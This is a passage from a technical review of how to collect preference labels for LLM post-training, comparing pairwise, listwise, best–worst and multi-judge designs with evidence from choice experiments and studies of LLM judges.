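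Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, fix the number of labels, generate a large pool of responses to each prompt, and use optimal design to choose which pairs the judge compares. In DPO experiments on film reviews and assistant conversations, this method used labels more efficiently than common ways of choosing pairs. A developer can therefore benefit from a larger pool of responses without asking the judge to compare more than two at a time.

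Gupta and colleagues come closest to holding the total number of responses constant. With Mistral, MPO trained on 25% of the data did better than DPO trained on 50%. MPO used four responses per prompt and DPO used two, so both learned from about the same number of responses, but MPO used half as many prompts. MPO also did better for the same training time, even though each step took longer. These tests suggest that the gain is not due only to more data or computation, but they don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using more responses per prompt.

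Greater contrast between good and bad responses probably explains part of the gain in some studies. Leng and colleagues built their good and bad sets from the responses the reward model scored highest and lowest, but their standard DPO baseline used a random pair from those sets. They point out that pairing the best response with the worst would be a stronger baseline. Pukdee and colleagues found the same kind of effect without changing the loss. With few labels, their reward models learned more from pairs of the best and worst responses than from pairs of the best and a random one, but the difference disappeared as the number of labels grew.

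The best evidence about the loss function comes from experiments that give every method the same responses. *LiPO* does this, and its better loss added about 2.3 points on one measure and 1.1 on the other, though the second difference is about the size of the reported uncertainty.

The number of responses per prompt also matters when developers test a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) kept the number of pairwise labels fixed and varied the number of responses per test prompt to see how well the tests predicted the reward model's performance in use. Tests with more responses per prompt better predicted how well the reward model would pick the best of several responses, but the benefit faded quickly if labels were limited. The extra responses made no significant difference in predicting how well the reward model would work for training a language model.

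## Is a larger comparison worth its cost to the judge?

A larger comparison is worthwhile if it gives more information for the same amount of the judge's work. Picking the best of many similar options usually doesn't, because under the Plackett–Luce model it gives less information than two pairwise comparisons. Ranking all the options can, if the judge spends most of the time reading them and stays nearly as consistent as with pairs.

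When the options are equally good, ranking ten of them gives as much information as 14.1 pairwise comparisons, so it saves the judge time if it takes less than about 14 times as long as comparing two. Naming the best of ten gives only as much information as 1.8 pairwise comparisons. If comparing a pair takes a minute, the judge has to find the best of ten in under 1 minute 48 seconds to save time.

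The time a larger set takes depends on what the judge is doing. With long documents, most of the time probably goes on reading, and ten documents take five times as long to read as two. With options that are quick to read but hard to tell apart, most of it goes on comparing. Finding the best of ten takes nine comparisons, and sorting all ten can take 22. In this table, the unit is one pairwise comparison:

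| Question | Information | Time, if reading dominates | Time, if comparing dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the best of five | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Name the best of ten | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Rank five | 5.4 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Rank ten | 14.1 | 5 | 22 |

Rankings give more than twice as much information per minute as pairwise comparisons when judges spend most of their time reading the options, but less when they spend most of it comparing them. Asking judges to pick the best option gives less information per minute than pairwise comparisons in both cases.

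Some of InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine responses at a time. This is a better use of their time than comparing two if it takes less than about 12 times as long, which seems likely for responses of several paragraphs.

The rule is less strict for a judge who hardly ever errs, like the one in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment with sets of 16.

### If the judge becomes less consistent

So far the rule assumes that the judge is as sensitive to quality in a large set as in a pair. Suppose instead that in a large set, each difference in log-weight has only s times its usual effect on the judge's choices. Economists call this sensitivity the scale of the choice model, and OECD guidance describes it as inversely proportional to the spread of the judge's random errors. At s = 0.7, the errors are about 1.4 times as large, and an option that would win 60% of its comparisons at s = 1 wins 57%.

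Fisher information is proportional to the square of the sensitivity, so at s = 0.7 it falls by about half. A ranking of ten options then yields 6.9 pair-equivalents instead of 14.1. If reading takes up most of the judge's time, the ranking is still more efficient than pairs, and would remain so until s fell to about 0.6. Naming the best of ten yields 0.9 instead of 1.8, so a single pair would be more informative even if the larger question took no extra time.

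The best evidence about s comes from choice experiments, in which economists ask people to choose among hypothetical options, such as travel routes with different times and prices. In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) gave different people questions of different complexity. They let the scale vary with five features of the survey, including the number of options per question and the number of questions. All five affected how consistently people chose.

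More options do not always make people's choices less consistent. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, used a similar method and found that the best design had five options per question and six questions per survey. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, a British follow-up to Caussade and colleagues' work, found that complexity mattered somewhat less than expected and that more complex surveys did not necessarily give poorer results.

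However, the review chapter *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* identifies the number of options as probably the feature most likely to reduce consistency. It cites Zhang and Adamowicz, who compared two-option and three-option questions and suggest that the added complexity might outweigh the benefit of offering people something closer to what they want.

These surveys are an imperfect guide to ranking ten chatbot responses, because they mostly ask for one favourite from a handful of short descriptions. A learner can measure s directly by giving some judges only pairs and using their answers as a baseline for the others, as Zhang and Adamowicz recommend and the chapter endorses. If the same difference in quality affects choices less in the larger sets than in pairs, the ratio of the two effects is s.

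Instead of one large question, a judge can answer several small ones, which people seem to tolerate well. According to the chapter, Czajkowski and colleagues asked each person 26 questions and saw no clear signs of fatigue. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, asked people between 6 and 24 questions and could not conclude that people given more questions were more likely to drop out. Twenty-six comparisons between pairs of equally good options would give nearly as much information as two rankings of ten options.

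### When the set changes what people prefer

A learner can average out random errors by asking more questions, but that does not help if the set of options itself changes what people prefer. Under Plackett–Luce, adding an option can never make another one more likely to be chosen.

In environmental surveys, one option is often to keep the status quo at no cost. The review chapter reports that Boyle and Özdemir found people more likely to choose this option when a question had three options than when it had two. If the options were otherwise similar, this contradicts Plackett–Luce and any other random utility model in which the value people place on an option doesn't depend on the other options.

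Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues found the opposite in *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, where people chose the status quo less often as the number of options grew. Plackett–Luce predicts such a fall, because the status quo has more rivals. But they also found that people chose the status quo more often when they had more questions to answer, which could be a sign of fatigue.

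People may also switch to a simpler rule when the set is large. The chapter describes a study in which people who saw four or five options besides the status quo seemed more likely to treat a high price as a sign of quality, which would lead an economist to misjudge how much they minded paying. A labeller facing ten long responses might similarly start to judge by length or layout, and the learning algorithm would fit the shortcut as if it were a preference.

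Studies disagree about how much these effects distort the final estimates. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on estimates of how much people would pay, while Chung and colleagues found that the number of options could change those estimates.

An option's place in the list can also affect the judge's choice. With a pair, the learner can ask in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. Ten options have more than 3.6 million orders, but ten rotations of one list are enough to put every option in every place once. Giving each judge a random order needs no extra questions, but it turns the bias into extra noise, which lowers s.

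### Questions between a winner and a full ranking

A judge can provide much of the information in a ranking without sorting every option. In best–worst scaling, the judge sees a few options, usually four, and names the best and the worst. If A is the best of four options and D is the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) notes that these two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs.

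These five results overlap, so they carry less information than five separate comparisons. If the four options are equally good and the judge's underlying ranking follows Plackett–Luce, a best–worst answer carries as much information as 3.6 pairwise comparisons, compared with 3.8 for a full ranking and 1.5 for naming only the best. If the judge instead picks the worst of the remaining three as a separate choice, with independent errors, the figure for best–worst falls to 2.8. Reading four options takes twice as long as reading two, so if reading takes up most of the judge's time, best–worst questions give more information per minute than pairwise ones under either assumption.

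Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with numerical ratings for measuring the emotional intensity of words and phrases. With the same total number of answers, best–worst scaling was significantly more reliable, most clearly when there were about five answers per item or fewer. But a best–worst answer requires the judge to read several items and a rating only one, so equal numbers of answers do not mean equal effort. The experiment also did not test pairwise comparisons.

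The WASSA organizers applied the method to whole tweets. They cite earlier findings that scores are reliable if there are twice as many sets of four as items. For 100 tweets, that means 200 sets, with each tweet appearing in eight of them on average.

With images, the judge can take in many options at once. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, showed people a reference image and a grid of others, and asked them to mark those most similar to it. Marking m of k images gives m(k − m) results, each stating that a marked image is more similar to the reference than an unmarked one. Marking 4 of 12 gives 32. Wilber et al. expected people to work faster because one screen replaces many and because human vision processes images in parallel. They also argued that researchers should measure cost by workers' time and pay, not by the number of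 results.

The 32 results are worth only about 7.1 pairwise comparisons if all 12 images are equally similar to the reference and people's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model. Ranking the four chosen images would raise this only to 7.2. When the options are nearly equal, the order of the top choices is mostly chance, so asking for it wastes the judge's time.

Grouping can also save time. *CrowdER* (2012) had online workers find duplicate records either by checking a list of pairs or by searching a group of records for matches. On a product database, a typical grouped task took about 15% less time than a pair-based one. At the same price per task, the pair-based version also attracted fewer workers. Finding duplicates is a factual task, though, and grouping may not speed up judgments of quality in the same way.

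### Language models as judges

A language model judge's workload depends on the number of calls it handles and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, a pairwise judge compares two, and a listwise judge ranks the whole set together. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that the number of calls needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of responses, while a listwise judge always needs one call.

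There is also a setwise approach, in which the model names the best of a small set and the winner goes on to meet new responses. The table gives the cost of judging ten responses of 500 tokens each. It leaves out the instructions and any reasoning that the judge writes:

| Method | Calls | Tokens of responses read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 10 | 5,000 | A score for each |
| Every pair | 45 | 45,000 | All pairwise results |
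| Winner stays on, pairs | 9 | 9,000 | The best response |
| Winner stays on, sets of four | 3 | 6,000 | The best response |
| Listwise | 1 | 5,000 | A full ranking |

Many recent judges reason at length before each verdict, so extra calls require more computation. Yu and colleagues found it computationally infeasible to run pairwise judges on the long lists in their benchmark.

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained to rank whole lists according to a stated principle such as preferring concise answers, put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, up from 71.3% before training. Training on the same lists converted into pairs raised accuracy to only 73.2%, so most of the improvement depended on training with whole lists.

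The benchmark probably favours listwise judges, however. Yu and colleagues produced the correct answers by having four language models score and rank all the responses to each prompt, then keeping the orders that most of the models agreed on. Two people checked each ranking, but they only approved or rejected it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, reached a different conclusion when they used judges' verdicts to train other language models. Their main judge, Qwen3-32B, had no special training in ranking lists. The table shows the trained models' scores on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, averaged over five runs:

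| Judge's verdicts | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Pointwise | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Listwise | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Every pair | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Every pair, contradictions removed | 52.9 | 52.5 |

Pairwise verdicts gave better results than listwise ones on most measures, although pointwise scores sometimes did better on a test of conversation. The methods used the same prompts but different amounts of judging. With eight responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts, while listwise judging takes one. Asking the listwise judge several times and averaging its rankings would make the comparison fairer. The extra verdicts may still be practical, since Liu and colleagues put the time for all the comparisons on one prompt at 1 to 10 seconds.

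The last row of the table uses contradictions between verdicts, which only separate comparisons can reveal. A judge who compares every pair may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues found such cycles in 5.0% of sets of four responses with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Random answers would produce cycles in 62.5% of sets, and newer judges may do better than these two. Their method finds an order that agrees with most of the verdicts and discards the verdicts that conflict with it. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the learner has no way to detect the judge's mistakes, though there may be just as many.

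### Other ways to spend the same effort

The learner can show one pair to more judges instead of showing one judge more options. Four judges' independent answers about a pair are worth four comparisons, about the same as one judge's ranking of four equally good options. The four judges read eight responses in total, twice as many as the single judge, but a misreading by the single judge can affect several pairs at once.

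Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out what extra judges do for regret. In each round, J judges compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference system. Each judge may be biased, and ω limits how far that judge's choice probabilities stray from the ideal ones, summed over all T rounds. The regret of their algorithm is of order

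√(T/J) + ω

up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds and unbiased judges, using four judges instead of one cuts regret from about 100 to 50, ignoring constants.

This takes four times as many answers. If the learner can collect only 10,000 answers, using four judges limits it to 2,500 rounds, with a regret of about 25. The average loss per round is 0.01, the same as for one judge over 10,000 rounds. Extra judges therefore let the learner collect the same number of answers while showing poor options in fewer rounds, but they don't make each answer more useful.

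Adding judges does not remove bias either. If each judge's probabilities are off by 0.2 percentage points on average, the errors add up to ω = 20 over 10,000 rounds, however many judges there are. A learner that pools the answers as if they were unbiased can have much higher regret, of order ω√T, or about 2,000 in this example. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to rounds about which the learner is still uncertain.

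Letting the judge decline to choose requires less extra effort from them than enlarging the comparison. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider people who weigh several priorities when deciding, for example, who should receive a donated kidney. Such a person may be indifferent because no priority favours either candidate, or conflicted because strong priorities point in opposite directions. If they have to choose anyway, their answer may be nearly random. If they can say that they cannot decide, the learner finds out that their priorities nearly balance, which narrows down the possible weights on those priorities.

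Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities and let the learner choose its questions. They measured the total error in the estimated weights, which can be at most 2, and averaged it over 40 simulated people. With moderate indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 if people could report being undecided. It was 0.16 if they always chose and their choices followed Bradley–Terry exactly, and 0.34 if the learner discarded the questions they could not answer. When people could report indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. Asking whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough.

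The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press the button to avoid thinking, and that the gain may be smaller if the learner cannot choose its questions. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a language model judge. With a prompt that led the judge to declare more ties, cycles fell from 6.7% to 2.3% of sets, but so did its accuracy on the pairs it decided, from 85.7% to 76.8%.
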